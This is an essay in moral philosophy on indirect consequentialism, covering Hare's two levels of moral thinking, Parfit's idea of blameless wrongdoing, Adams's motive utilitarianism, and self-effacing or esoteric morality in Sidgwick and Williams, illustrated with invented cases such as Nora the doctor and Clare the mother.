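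On a quiet afternoon, Nora might compare her principle with a more impartial one, on which parents would give every child's interests equal weight in each decision. An archangel could follow that principle easily, but human parents would find it hard. They know much more about their own children's needs than about other children's, and an exhausted parent could easily convince herself that it was someone else's turn to get up. Children also need a few adults they can count on, and most children will have them if most parents accept the partial principle. Nora therefore has an impartial reason to keep her principle and to want other parents to share it.

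As an invented example, suppose that on 990 of 1,000 occasions the partial principle does 2 units more good than the impartial one, and that on the other 10 it does 60 units less. It gains 1,980 units and loses 600, so it is clearly the better one to accept. If there were 40 bad occasions instead of 10, it would gain 1,920 units and lose 2,400. Where emergencies were that common, parents might need a different principle.

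Suppose Nora is driving behind her daughter's school bus when it crashes, and she is the only doctor there. Her daughter has a broken arm and is screaming for her. A boy she has never met is bleeding heavily and may die. As a mother she feels she should go to her daughter, and as a doctor she feels she should treat the most urgent case first. Her principles conflict, so she has to think critically, if only for a second or two. She imagines herself in each child's position and would much rather wait ten minutes with a broken arm than bleed to death, so she treats the boy.

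Nora still believes that parents should look after their own children first. In Hare's terms, she has overridden the principle in this one case, and she feels dreadful about leaving her daughter to cry. Hare would take her distress as a sign of a good upbringing. He makes a similar point about the captain in the film *The Cruel Sea*, who drops depth charges on an enemy submarine although they will kill the shipwrecked sailors in the water. If he lets the submarine go, it will sink more ships and kill more people. He is in anguish, and we would think less of him if he were calm.

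The crash is an easy case because so much more is at stake for the boy. If his injuries looked only slightly worse than her daughter's and Nora had no time to examine either child properly, she might do better to stay with her daughter. Her guess could easily be wrong, and a child could not count on a mother who was ready to leave her because of such guesses.

It is harder to say how strong the principle should be in ordinary life. Nagel quotes Hare's remark that he might have much more exacting principles if he were as saintly as Albert Schweitzer or Mother Teresa. In the London Review of Books, Nagel objected that this lets people's natural partiality override the demands of impartiality. Hare can reasonably reject a principle that people could never learn to live by, but he has less excuse for rejecting one that they could live by and would rather not. Parents who spend a great deal on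 a child's third holiday of the year could probably learn to give some of that money away without becoming less devoted. It is much easier to defend Nora's getting up in the night than everything that parents ordinarily do for their children.

### Principles and characters

Hare's two levels are kinds of thinking, and people choose a set of principles at the critical level. Railton's distinction instead concerns people's motives and characters. Juan does not need a principle that husbands should be kind to their wives, because he loves Linda. If Nora went to her daughter at night because parents ought to, she would sound rather like Helen, who explained her loyalty to her friend in terms of duty.

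Hare has a partial answer to this, because he speaks almost interchangeably of instilling principles, dispositions, motivations and intuitions. The love that gets Nora out of bed could therefore be among the things he wants parents to acquire. But he writes mostly about what people feel they ought to do, and Nora's daughter might prefer a mother who wasn't thinking about what she ought to do.

Hare and Railton also have different reasons for thinking that people should not always aim at the best outcome. Hare's main reason is that they would so often make mistakes. With perfect knowledge, unlimited time and no bias, they could think like archangels and would not need intuitive principles. Railton's reason does not depend on mistakes, since Juan's love may be worth having even when he knows it is leading him to do less good. Hare's test of how closely people's acts match an archangel's also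 seems to leave out the good that affection does apart from any particular act. A consequentialist could correct this by counting all the effects of accepting a principle, including those on how people feel about one another.

### Can one person think in both ways?

Bernard Williams thought that one mind could not combine the two levels in the way Hare supposed. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), he argues that at the critical level loyalty is a device for producing useful acts. Loyal people do not see it that way, and loyalty would not produce those acts if they did. Nora is reliable at three in the morning because her daughter matters to her, not because parental devotion has good effects. Loyalty is a way of feeling and judging as well as acting, and loyal people value it for its own sake. The more thoroughly Nora has acquired it, the stranger she should find her own account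 of it when she thinks critically.

Sidgwick was prepared to let some people hold the theory while others had the loyalty, an arrangement Williams called "Government House utilitarianism". Hare expects the same person to have both, reflecting in what the eighteenth-century bishop Joseph Butler called a "cool hour" and then going back to her ordinary life. Williams thought it artificial to suppose that someone could alternate between deep commitments and reflections so alien to them. Under pressure, Nora would need to make herself forget what she had concluded in the cool hour, or it might weaken her loyalty just when her daughter needed it. She is also still the woman who gets up in the night when she reflects, and Williams doubted that she could step outside all her attachments at once and assess them without relying on any of them.

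Hare anticipated the objection in *Moral Thinking* and returned to it in *Hare and Critics* (1988), a volume of essays on his work with his replies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his answer that a commander in battle can think at the same time about tactics, the overall aim of victory and the principles he learned in training, such as concentrating his forces. If a commander can do this, Nora should be able to think at both levels without forgetting anything.

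The example shows that people can keep an aim in mind along with principles that serve it. But a commander loses nothing by regarding the concentration of force as a means to victory, because he only ever valued it as a means. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, the comparison suits rules of thumb, and Hare had insisted that moral principles are more than that. The captain in *The Cruel Sea* would have been a better example. He is horrified at killing the men in the water even as he judges that he must, so moral feeling and a judgement about consequences can exist together. But even he is thinking about the men, not about his horror as a useful product of his upbringing.

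Williams pressed this point in his contribution to *Hare and Critics*, where he wrote that moral responses "constitute a way of seeing the situation". He denied that anyone could see a situation in that way and also see it as an archangel would, for whom only the satisfaction of preferences matters and moral responses are merely a means to it.

One could defend Hare by saying that a person is only vividly aware of one of the two views at a time, so they never clash. Levy (1994), in *The Coherence of Two-Level Utilitarianism*, remarks that even if this could work it would be "a sort of mystification". That seems fair, because if Nora's loyalty survives only while she is not thinking about what justifies it, she has avoided the conflict without resolving it.

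Levy frames his discussion in terms of tastes, which offer Hare a more promising comparison. A man might start eating fish on his doctor's advice and come to love it. He can then truthfully say both that he eats fish because he likes it and that doing so is good for his heart. Knowing how he acquired the taste does not stop him enjoying it. But he does not think that everyone ought to like fish or that fish has a claim on him, whereas Nora thinks that her daughter has a special claim on her. Her belief appears to contradict the critical judgement that no child matters more than any other.

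Hare can remove some of the contradiction. In his account, "ought" settles what to do only at the critical level, and at the intuitive level other considerations can override it. Nora can therefore think that a mother ought not to leave her injured child, and also that she ought to leave hers now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Hare should also have allowed people to develop new moral concepts at the intuitive level. Nora could then say that leaving her daughter was the right choice but morally bad, and mean more than that she felt bad about it.

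Many parents know that children do better when somebody dotes on them, and they go on doting, so Williams does not show that nobody can think in both ways. His objection is strongest against the idea that loyalty is *merely* a means. Nora can be glad that her loyalty is useful without caring about her daughter any less, but Hare also holds that only its usefulness ultimately justifies it. Nagel found this hard to believe. When we recoil from betraying someone who trusts us, the reason seems to lie in what we would be doing to that person, and Nagel complained in the London Review of Books that Hare has to treat this impression as a kind of illusion. Nora could accept everything Hare says about the good effects of parental devotion and still believe that "she's my daughter" was a reason before anyone considered those effects. She could then think about the effects without strain, but she would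 disagree with Hare that critical thinking can do without such reasons.

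## If love leads someone to do less good, has she acted wrongly?

Nora left her injured daughter to treat a boy who might have died. Many parents in her place would have stayed with their own child. Parfit argues that a consequentialist should think such a parent acts wrongly but may deserve no blame, because it would have been wrong for her to get rid of the love that made her stay.

Parfit arrives at this by applying consequentialism to acts and motives separately. People ought to do whatever would make the outcome best, and the best motives are those with the best effects, among the motives that humans can have. He applies the same standard to everything else that affects how well things go, including the climate and the colour of our eyes. Since people can change their motives to some extent, they ought to acquire or keep one of the best sets of motives.

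People rarely know exactly what their acts will lead to, so Parfit distinguishes what is objectively right from what is subjectively right. A doctor who does something very likely to kill his patient deserves blame even if it saves him. In risky cases, people ought subjectively to choose the act with the greatest expected goodness, which is the sum of each possible result's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a rescuer who goes west has a one in four chance of saving 100 lives and will otherwise save 20. The expected number of lives saved is 25 + 15 = 40, so he should go west even if going east would certainly save 30.

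On this view, someone who does what she believes will make the outcome worse acts wrongly. Parfit usually uses "wrong" in the subjective sense and offers "blameworthy" as a synonym. This is a little awkward, because he goes on to describe wrong acts for which nobody deserves blame.

### A world of pure do-gooders

Parfit calls people *pure do-gooders* if they are always disposed to do what they believe would make the outcome best. He thinks the world would probably go worse if everyone were like this than if people had certain other motives. Most happiness comes from acting on strong desires, such as love for particular people, the wish to do one's work well and the desires people most want to pursue in their spare time. Pure do-gooders would seldom act on these desires because they would nearly always be trying to improve the world as a whole. Even if each of their acts was the best available,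 they might be much less happy than people who cared more about their own families and work.

People also deceive themselves about the effects of what they want to do. A man who wants his rival dead can easily come to believe that the rival's death would make the world better. So it is better if people are strongly disposed not to kill, and this disposition gives way only when they believe that killing would make the outcome very much better. Parfit says the same, less strongly, about deception and coercion. Hare had a similar reason for wanting people to find lying disgusting, but Parfit's point about happiness would hold even if nobody made mistakes.

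A theory is *indirectly self-defeating* if people achieve its aims less well when they try to achieve them. Parfit assumes that this is true of consequentialism when everyone tries at once, but he denies that the theory therefore fails in its own terms. According to consequentialism, people should make outcomes as good as possible, so if a world of pure do-gooders would go worse, they should not become pure do-gooders. The problem would be more serious if people achieved a theory's aims less well when they succeeded in doing what it requires.

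Parfit does not try to prove that a world of pure do-gooders would go worse. He points out that most people could not become pure do-gooders anyway, even if they were convinced that they should. J. L. Mackie thought this made act utilitarianism "the ethics of fantasy" and was a good reason to reject it. Parfit replies that this objection makes sense if people invent morality, as Mackie believed, but that on other views the true theory might be one that few people could live up to. In either case, consequentialists ought to have the best motives they can.

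This defence of ordinary motives is weaker than it looks, because something that would be bad if everyone did it may be good if one person does. When Parfit was writing, in January 1983, he could safely predict that most people would go on loving their families and that there would be a great deal of suffering he could help to prevent. In that situation, he says, the outcome might be better if he avoided close personal ties and became a pure do-gooder. With luck he would get some happiness from believing that he was doing good, but otherwise his life would be much worse than it could have been, and he might reasonably ask why he should be one of the few to make the sacrifice.

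Parfit therefore considers Collective Consequentialism, on which each person should have the motives that would be best if everyone had them. Under ordinary consequentialism, a rich man should give almost all his income to the poor, since most other rich people give very little. Under the collective version, he might have to give only a half or a quarter, because that might be the best amount for everyone as rich as he is to give. Parfit finds this appealing, but he notes that under some versions people should ignore what others will actually do, sometimes with disastrous results. Railton rejected rule consequentialism for much the same reason.

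When Parfit introduces Clare, the mother in his main example, he supposes that everyone believes consequentialism and has one of the best sets of motives. Real parents cannot assume this, but their love for their children is probably still worth keeping, since unloved children suffer badly and nobody else can easily take a parent's place. It is less obvious that a consequentialist considering marriage, or a career she would love, can rely on the same defence when so few people are helping the poor.

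### Clare's defence

In Parfit's example *Clare's Decision*, Clare can either give her child some benefit or give a much greater benefit to an unfortunate stranger. Because she loves her child, she benefits him. She may think it is good in itself for parents to look after their own children, but she believes she has made the outcome worse even allowing for this. She could have done the better act if she had wanted to, as Juan could have when he made his extra trip to see Linda.

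In Parfit's example, Clare says that her love for her child led her to act wrongly, but that it would be wrong to make herself stop loving him. She thinks losing that love would do more harm than the wrong acts it sometimes causes. Parfit calls a wrong act *blameless wrongdoing* when it comes from a motive that it would be wrong to lose. Clare need not think of herself as a bad person, feel remorse or resolve to act differently next time.

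One might object that Clare could have avoided the harm, unlike a surgeon who cannot help causing some pain even when giving the best treatment. She chose to favour her child, and nothing about being a loving mother physically prevented her from helping the stranger. Clare replies that she would have acted differently only if her motives had been different, and that those motives would have made things worse overall.

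That reply may fail in what Parfit calls the *Imagined Case*, where Clare can save either her child or several strangers, and saves her child. If she had never loved him, he would have had a much worse life, but the strangers would have lived, and the outcome might have been better overall. Clare therefore has to defend herself by appealing to what she had reason to believe. While her child was growing up, she had no reason to expect that loving him would lead to several deaths, so it was subjectively right to let herself love him.

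Should the mother have tried to stop loving her child when she learned that the strangers were in danger? Parfit says that she couldn't have done it in time. People can change their deepest motives only slowly, and the strangers would have died before she succeeded. Her child would then have had an unloving mother, and nobody would have gained.

She also could not have acquired beforehand a love that would "switch off" whenever it threatened other people's lives. Parfit agrees that such a love might be better than ordinary love. Such emergencies are rare, so it could feel much the same the rest of the time. But he thinks human beings are incapable of this "fine-tuning".

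Clare probably could not have switched off her love, but she may not have needed to in order to act differently. Nora went on loving her daughter while she treated the boy. Parfit himself thinks that the best disposition not to kill would give way when enough was at stake, and it is not clear why the best parental love could not do the same. A mother who would save several strangers in an emergency she will almost certainly never face might be just as devoted in ordinary life. If so, Clare did not have the best motives she could have had, although it would still have been wrong for her to lose her love altogether. Her defence is more convincing when she favours her child in everyday matters, because a mother who kept asking whether a stranger needed her more would be a different kind of mother.

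### Could Clare have done otherwise?

Philosophers often say that "ought" implies "can", meaning that people are not obliged to do what they cannot do. If Clare's motives made it causally impossible for her to help the strangers, it seems that she was not obliged to help them. Parfit replies that an act is impossible in the relevant sense only if she could not have done it whatever her motives had been. If motives do not fully determine what people do, Clare can say instead that acting against her love would have been very hard. She would then be morally bad only in a very weak sense.

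Some philosophers accept the objection and use it to argue that Clare did not act wrongly. Mason (2002), in *Against Blameless Wrongdoing*, argues that consequentialists should treat an act's motives and side effects as part of the act, so they cannot evaluate the act and its motives separately. In her view, if Clare could not have helped the stranger while loving her child as she should, helping the stranger was not an option, and she did nothing wrong by choosing the best remaining option.

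But as Skidmore (2017) points out in *Does 'Ought' Imply 'Might'?*, being unwilling to do something is different from being unable to do it. He will not go to the cinema this week because he does not want to see any of the films showing nearby, but he certainly could go. He develops Mason's example of Angela, who is so lazy and malevolent that trying to become a better person would only make things worse. Her present motives may therefore be the best she can have. One morning she drives past a toddler drowning in a wading pool and does not stop. If her motives determined what she was able to do, we would have to conclude that she did the right thing. That is hard to believe, and if Angela could have stopped, then Clare could have helped the stranger.

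McDougal (2022), in *When a Free Act Costs a Motive*, agrees that people can usually act otherwise, but argues that the losses from an act that seems better may outweigh its benefits. In one example, Deirdre is carrying her daughter when her son starts fussing to be picked up too. She needs both hands to lift him, so she would have to put her daughter down, and her daughter would then throw a worse tantrum. Deirdre can pick up her son, and he would be happier if she did, but the overall outcome would be worse. Similarly, Clare may be able to help the stranger only if her motives as a mother are different, at least for a moment. Anything lost through that change counts against helping him.

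McDougal adds that if Clare could have helped the stranger with her motives unchanged, she failed to do what she should. His argument is persuasive when the stranger's gain is fairly small and the child would be hurt to find his mother hesitating. It is a much weaker defense of her in the Imagined Case. If the change in her motives would have lasted only a moment, it could hardly have been as bad as the deaths of several people.

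Parfit discusses a further objection, that Clare cannot avoid acting wrongly. She acts wrongly if she lets herself become a pure do-gooder, but better motives will sometimes lead her to do what she believes is wrong. Parfit answers that the most plausible part of the principle that "ought" implies "can" concerns blame. It is hard to believe that somebody could deserve blame no matter what she did, and consequentialism does not imply that Clare could. He accepts that this may not satisfy everyone, but notes that some of the strongest opponents of consequentialism also think that people can face situations where every option is wrong.

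### A good disposition and a wrong act

It would be simpler to say that Clare did nothing wrong, because she acted on a motive that she ought to have. Most non-consequentialists will be inclined to agree. They will feel even more strongly about another of Parfit's examples, in which Clare refrains from killing someone although she correctly believes that killing him would make the outcome better. By her own theory, refraining is also wrong, and is blameless only because she ought to keep her strong disposition not to kill.

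Parfit argues that an act can be wrong even though it comes from a disposition that one ought to have. In his example *My Moral Corruption*, he imagines that he has a public career that a scandal would ruin. A criminal he once exposed has been released and wants revenge. The criminal threatens to have Parfit's children killed unless Parfit lets himself be filmed doing something obscene. The criminal plans to use the film later to blackmail Parfit into helping with minor crimes. Parfit knows that he will give in to the blackmail, because he is not saintly enough to sacrifice his career.

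Parfit ought to let the criminal make the film, since his children will die if he refuses. But he will then be disposed to help with the criminal's crimes. He could lose this disposition by giving up his career, but the criminal has promised to kill the children if he does that. So he ought to acquire the disposition, and it would be wrong for him to lose it. He still acts wrongly each time he helps with a crime. If he refused, the criminal would release the film and wreck his career, but would leave the children alone. The criminal has arranged this because he enjoys making Parfit do what Parfit believes is wrong.

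The example succeeds, and non-consequentialists can accept it too. An act is not right merely because it comes from a disposition that is right to have. Parfit (2001) later made a similar argument about rationality, against the philosopher David Gauthier. A disposition to ignore threats might once have saved someone's life, but this gives him no reason to keep ignoring them when doing so will get him killed. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit makes the same point about useful beliefs, which may be false however much good they do.

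But the example does not show that acting from love is ever wrong. The disposition to give in to blackmail is worth having only because of the criminal's threats, whereas love for one's child seems a good response to the child. The blog post *Adams' Critique of Global Consequentialism* (2020) draws this distinction using a case like Chappell's, in which a demon's threat makes a vicious desire worth acquiring even though the desire would still be contemptible. Someone who thinks Clare acted rightly can therefore accept Parfit's conclusion about the blackmail and still say that her act was right because her love was fitting, not because it was useful.

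### Adams on motives and conscience

The blog post's title refers to Robert Adams, whose view of duty Railton rejected. Adams had described the conflict between good motives and right acts in *Motive Utilitarianism* (1976), eight years before Parfit's book appeared. *Motive Utilitarianism* is named for the view that one pattern of motivation is morally better than another to the extent that it has more utility. Adams's example is Jack, an art lover visiting the cathedral at Chartres for the first time. Jack means to stay for the morning but is so excited that he stays all day. By the afternoon he is looking at carvings on the choir screen that he does not much enjoy and will hardly remember. Because of the delay he will miss dinner, drive for hours in the dark, which he hates, and have trouble finding somewhere to sleep. He knows he would be happier on balance if he left, but he wants to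 see everything.

Skidmore reports that the philosopher Fred Feldman put numbers on the example. A morning in the cathedral is worth 10 if Jack wants to see everything, but only 5 if he is trying to maximise utility. Leaving early adds 2, and staying into the afternoon subtracts 2. The Jack who wants to see everything stays and gets 10 − 2 = 8, while the Jack who is maximising utility leaves early and gets 5 + 2 = 7. The first Jack would get 12 if he left early, but he is too enthusiastic to leave. Adams thought that anyone anxious to get as much utility as possible out of the day would enjoy it less.

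Suppose that Jack had once been an excessively conscientious utilitarian and had trained himself to be more carefree. Adams denied that staying too long in the cathedral would then be just part of a larger right act, in the way that hitting the ground is part of jumping from a burning building. Jack can still decide to leave, whereas a man who has jumped cannot decide not to land. Clare, too, had a new choice to make when she met the stranger.

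Adams worried less about the conflict itself than about its effect on the idea of moral obligation. If utilitarians think that Jack ought to leave, but also that it is better for him not to care whether he does what he ought, they do not seem to take "ought" very seriously. Adams preferred a view he called *conscience utilitarianism*, on which we have a moral duty to do something if and only if the most useful kind of conscience we could have would demand it. That conscience would be strongly opposed to doing serious harm and to having bad motives, but not to small losses of utility, so Jack does nothing wrong. Shoplifting and pointless lies would still be wrong even when they did very little harm, because a useful conscience would object to them.

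This view gives different verdicts on Clare's two cases. The most useful conscience would probably permit a mother to favour her child in many everyday matters, although it might not if the stranger's need was very great. It is much less likely to permit this when several people will die. Adams considers a related case in which a person can do an important duty only by sacrificing a friend's happiness. He does not know whether it is ever best to be unable to make such a sacrifice. If it is, he says, the person who fails in her duty ought to feel guilty, even though she could have done it only with motives she should be ashamed of. Parfit's Clare, by contrast, thinks she should feel no remorse, even about the strangers who died.

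In *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?*, a review of Parfit's book, Adams (1989) argued that an act is not morally wrong at all if the person was fully responsible for it and yet ought not to feel any remorse. A good motive can reduce the blame someone deserves, but Parfit removes the blame entirely. Consequentialists could say that by "wrong" they only mean that a better outcome was available. Their account of wrongness would then be true by definition, and Adams does not think the word means this.

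Skidmore defends the idea of blameless wrongdoing by comparing it with harmless mistakes. Jack hears a guide say that the cathedral burned in 1194. He had thought it was 1195, but he doesn't bother to write down the correct date. Two years later, he tells a friend that it was 1195. He could easily have avoided this false belief, but nobody would accuse him of not caring about the truth. Skidmore argues that a good person can likewise be serious about morality without minding every small failure to do the most good.

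This is a good answer on Jack's behalf, but the deaths of several people are much more serious than getting a date wrong. Parfit would do better to drop the claim that Clare should feel no remorse. By his own account, people ought to feel remorse when that would make the outcome better, so whether Clare should feel it depends on the effects. Hare thought that decent people feel guilty even when they have chosen rightly, and Nora's distress did not make her a worse mother or a worse doctor. A Clare haunted by the strangers' deaths might be more careful about other people's lives and no less loving to her child. She could believe she had done something terribly wrong without wishing she had never loved him.

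Conscience utilitarianism keeps the connection between wrongness and guilt, but it faces a problem about blackmail as well as Railton's objection. Suppose the criminal had threatened to kill Parfit's children unless he stopped feeling that the crimes were wrong. The most useful conscience for him would then not object to them, so on this view he would have no duty to refuse. Adams could reply that he meant the conscience that is most useful for people in general, but he would then need to explain why that conscience should determine what is right for someone in a very unusual situation.

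### Trying to have the best motives

Parfit's defence assumes that people who should not aim directly at the best outcome can aim at having the best motives instead. Wiland (2008) challenges this in *On Indirectly Self-defeating Moral Theories*. He argues that the considerations that can prevent people from achieving a theory's aims when they try to do what it recommends can also prevent them when they try to adopt the dispositions it recommends. Parfit has changed only what people choose, and Wiland thinks the problem lies in choosing itself. In *The Limits of Maximization* (2010), he makes the same argument about consequentialists who try to choose the best way of making decisions.

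Parfit says that people deceive themselves about the effects of acts they want to do, and they are unlikely to be more honest about the effects of motives. A man who is bored with his family could persuade himself that he would do more good if he were less devoted to them. Martha, in Adams's example, has a different problem. She is a utilitarian who is completely dominated by the desire to do the most good. She realises that she and the people around her would be happier if she took a strong interest in particular things for their own sake, but she repeatedly tries to and fails. Another woman, Mary, has always had such interests without having to work at them. Mary's motives have done more good than Martha's, even though Martha's acts have been the best ones open to her.

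Wiland is right that moving from acts to motives does not guarantee success. However, trying to change one's motives is itself an act, and according to consequentialism, one should try only if it is likely to do good. If Martha's efforts only make her miserable, she should stop. Parfit also considers people who cannot change their dispositions at all. He replies that any resulting harm does not count against consequentialism, because it comes from dispositions that, according to the theory, they should not have if they can avoid it.

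Clare is also in a much easier position than Martha. She did not choose to love her child for the good effects, and she only has to avoid interfering with that love. Wiland's argument therefore applies mainly to people who lack good motives and have to acquire them deliberately. On this argument, consequentialism could still be true, but it would be less useful to the people who most need its advice. Martha might have had more success if she had never become a utilitarian, and if so, her own theory would give her a reason to wish she did not believe it.

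## Can a moral theory be true if it tells people not to believe it?

Suppose a hypnotist could make Martha stop believing in utilitarianism, leave her with the ordinary belief that friends and hobbies matter for their own sake, and make her forget the visit. If this would make her and the people around her happier, utilitarianism implies that she should be hypnotized.

A theory is *self-effacing* if it requires people to believe some other theory. Parfit distinguishes this from being self-defeating. If consequentialism is indirectly self-defeating, a change of motives may be enough to solve the problem, as with Clare, who loves her child and is still a consequentialist. A self-effacing theory requires a change of belief as well, either because believing it does harm or because people cannot acquire better motives while they believe it. People who abandoned consequentialism for this reason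 would be doing what it required. If things then went better, they would have achieved its aim, which is the best possible outcome, whether or not anyone believes the theory.

Parfit describes one way in which consequentialism might require people not to believe it. Someone who believes in blameless wrongdoing thinks that some of her wrong acts call for no remorse. She may gradually stop minding whether her acts are wrong, and perhaps people take morality seriously only if they feel remorse every time they break its rules. On many versions of consequentialism, stealing is bad only when it makes the outcome worse. If people did more good when they believed that stealing was wrong in itself, consequentialism would require them to believe this. It would not recommend exactly the morality that most people have now. Parfit suggests that the most useful morality would demand much more of the rich,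 who gave away less than one per cent of their incomes when he was writing.

A theory is wholly self-effacing if it implies that everyone should believe something else, and partly self-effacing if it implies that only some people should. Parfit thinks that consequentialism is at most partly self-effacing. If it is, the few who still believed it might have to keep it from everyone else, which would make it *esoteric*, a word he takes from Sidgwick. Collective Consequentialism could not be esoteric in this way, because it recommends to everyone the theory that would be best if everyone believed it.

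Hare's view is not esoteric either. Nora goes to her daughter at night without thinking about the general good, but she is free to know why parents should be like that. Cholbi (2020), in *What's Wrong with Esoteric Morality*, calls such theories "indirect". On an indirect theory, people should not reason from the fundamental principle all the time, whereas an esoteric theory implies that some people should not believe the principle at all.

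### The demon and Satan

Railton imagines a demon who punishes people for not being Kantians, a case of complete self-effacement. He adds that consequentialists might even have reason to erase their theory from human memory and make sure it never came back. But their reason would be the terrible punishments, so consequences would still matter morally.

Railton concludes that we should distinguish a theory's truth-conditions (what would make it true) from its acceptance-conditions (when people should accept it). Philosophers readily draw this distinction in other subjects. In one of Parfit's examples, a fatally ill man pays a hypnotist to make him believe he is healthy. The belief may make his last months happier even though it is false.

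Kantians need this distinction as much as utilitarians do, so it is not just a way to get consequentialists out of trouble. Parfit supports this with a case in which Satan exists and God does not. Satan cannot change which moral theory is best, but he makes belief in it have bad effects by the theory's own standards. If the best theory is utilitarianism, everyone is worse off when people believe it. If the best theory forbids people to deceive, coerce or treat others unjustly, those who believe it become more deceitful, coercive and unjust, despite their good intentions. Nobody would conclude from this that deceit and injustice are all right.

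Parfit accepts that the bad effects of believing a theory might still refute it if people cause them by successfully doing what the theory tells them to do. Satan's interference, by contrast, is a separate fact about the world, and Parfit suggests that the same is true of the psychology of pure do-gooders who cannot change.

This seems right, although Martha's difficulty is much more ordinary than the one in the Satan example, and we may reasonably be disappointed if many people are like her. But as Parfit observes, we can only hope that the best theory would tell people to believe it, and the truth could be more convoluted.

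### Does usefulness support a belief?

Parfit argues that a theory does not support a belief just by telling people to adopt it. He makes this point about the Self-interest Theory, on which it is rational for each person to do whatever will be best for himself. If the same is true of consequentialism, Martha cannot say that utilitarianism has shown that friends have special claims on us just because it tells her to believe they do, convenient as that would be for her.

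He imagines that everyone is transparent, so nobody can lie convincingly. Many useful agreements depend on people keeping promises even when they would do better to break them. In a transparent world, others would exclude anyone known to keep only the promises that suited them, so it would be in people's interest to become trustworthy. If they could do this only by coming to believe that it is rational to keep promises at their own expense, then according to the Self-interest Theory, they should acquire that belief. Some philosophers have thought this would prove that the belief is correct, and therefore that moral reasons can outweigh self-interested ones.

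Parfit's objection is a dilemma. Either the Self-interest Theory is true or it is not.

- *If it is true*, the belief about promises is false, because the theory implies that keeping such promises is irrational.
- *If it is false*, its recommendation gives the belief no support. Some other false theory might tell us to believe that the moon is blue.

The belief about promises may still be true, but someone who thinks so will need another argument for it.

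For readers who are not convinced, Parfit adds the example *My Slavery*. He shares a desert island with a man who forces him to work by threatening to blow up the island with a bomb. The man always carries out his threats, even when this is worse for himself. Both men are transparent, so if Parfit became someone who ignored all threats, the man would see that threatening him was pointless, and Parfit would be free. If Parfit could do this only by making himself believe that it is always rational to ignore threats, it would be rational for him to acquire that belief, because the risk is small and he would almost certainly escape a wretched life.

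He does so, and he is free. Then the other man forgets for a moment and demands a coconut that Parfit has just picked, with the usual threat. Parfit knows the threat is real, but he acts on his new belief and refuses, and the man blows them both up. Parfit concludes that it was rational to acquire the belief, though it was false and he was unlucky. It was irrational to act on it, since refusing was disastrous for him and good for nobody.

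He draws the same conclusion about morality. An act may not be wrong even if we ought to make ourselves believe that it is. After her hypnosis, Martha may believe that it is wrong to let a friend down to do more good for strangers. If utilitarianism is true, that belief is false, however much good it does. If utilitarianism is false, she may be right about her friend, but not because her belief has good effects. A consequentialist can therefore justify Martha's having an ordinary view of friendship without showing that the view itself is justified.

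The dilemma works against any theory that contradicts the belief it recommends, but not against every theory that values useful beliefs. For a rule consequentialist, the good effects of accepting a rule against stealing are part of what makes stealing wrong. Parfit's argument assumes that an act's wrongness does not depend in this way on what it would be useful for people to accept, and his opponents question this.

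### When the cord is cut

Even if a theory can be true when nobody should believe it, forgetting it may be dangerous. Parfit imagines that everyone comes to believe consequentialism and then decides that believing an improved version of ordinary morality would have better effects. They cannot simply choose to believe it, because people rarely change their minds about what is true just because a different belief would be useful. Hypnotists might change everyone's beliefs, and parents might bring up the next generation differently. People would also have to forget why they had done this and hide the evidence from future historians, because they could not keep the new beliefs if they remembered how they got them.

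Later the world changes, and the new morality starts to do harm. It might make nuclear war more likely, for instance. The people who adopted it would have replaced it at once, since they wanted it only for its effects. But their descendants think it is true. Parfit says "the cord is cut," meaning that the morality is no longer connected to the reason for having it. A change in its effects therefore gives nobody a reason to revise it.

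Suppose that the new morality does 1 unit more good each year than consequentialism would for 60 years, until a new weapon appears, and 20 units less each year after that. If nobody remembers consequentialism, then after a century the new morality has done 740 units less good than consequentialism would have, since it gained 60 units and then lost 40 × 20 = 800. If people can go back to consequentialism within two years of the weapon's appearance, they lose at most 40 units and are still at least 20 ahead.

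Parfit therefore thinks that a few people should continue to believe consequentialism and preserve convincing evidence of what the others did. They would reveal it only if the common morality became disastrous. The others would then learn that their beliefs resulted from self-deception and lose confidence in them. This is his main reason for thinking that consequentialism would be at most partly self-effacing.

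He may exaggerate the danger. Hardly anyone thinks disaster is morally irrelevant. Someone who thinks promises are sacred can still see that a nuclear war would be dreadful, and might well change his mind about promises if keeping them was about to cause one. The danger is greater when the harm is gradual, or when people see it as something they must accept in order to do right.

If believing consequentialism makes people colder, the guardians would also have to accept that for everyone else's sake. Martha, who has tried and failed to care about anything else, might be a good candidate. The guardians would have to pass the secret on for generations and decide when the common morality had become bad enough to expose, and nobody else could tell them if they were wrong.

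### Sidgwick's secret

Sidgwick had already accepted that a utilitarian might have to keep some of his moral opinions to himself. He reached this view by asking when a utilitarian may make exceptions to useful rules. In one of his examples, someone lies when asked how he voted in a secret ballot. If the lie is right for him, it is right for anyone who is asked, and he can openly recommend it to everyone as a more refined rule about lying.

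Other exceptions do good only while they are rare. Sidgwick says that if everybody refused to have children, a utilitarian would have to regard it as the greatest crime imaginable, but a few people may remain celibate because plenty of others will want children. Everyone can know this without harm, since knowing that celibacy is allowed does not make people want children any less. But if people generally agreed that anyone may lie when few others do, they would soon stop feeling that lying was wrong, and the general habit of honesty that such lies rely on would disappear. Someone who thinks he may tell such a lie therefore has a reason not to say so.

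Sidgwick concluded that it may be right to teach some people openly what it would be wrong to teach to others, and right to do in secret "what it would be wrong to do in the face of the world". He thought it would be bad for people in general to believe this, because they are already inclined to hide their misdeeds. The opinion that secrecy can make an act right should therefore be kept fairly secret, he thought, and so should the doctrine that an esoteric morality is useful, although he published both himself. A utilitarian might even wish that most people would reject utilitarianism, if they were likely to apply it badly.

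He admitted that these conclusions were paradoxical and went against ordinary people's consciences. He also thought that a conscientious person could very seldom be sure that a secret exception would do no harm. In a community of enlightened utilitarians the difficulty would disappear, because nobody could expect others to act on principles different from his own.

Voiron and Puumala (2025), in *Climate Esoteric Morality and the Problem of Inconsequentialism*, consider whether a moral theory that tells people not to believe it could help with climate change, where one person's emissions may make no difference to the harm. Act consequentialism then seems to permit a pointless drive in the country, but it might be better if people thought such drives were wrong.

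### Government House and the publicity condition

Williams found Sidgwick's arrangement repellent. He called it "Government House utilitarianism", after the residence of a colonial governor. The phrase compares those who believe the theory with colonial administrators who manage a native population for its own good without telling it how they make decisions. Parfit agrees that nobody could welcome such a conclusion, and that deceiving people about morality may seem especially wrong to those who think deception is wrong. He stresses that his own guardians need no special status and would not govern anyone. They would still be hiding from other people that those people's moral beliefs came from hypnosis.

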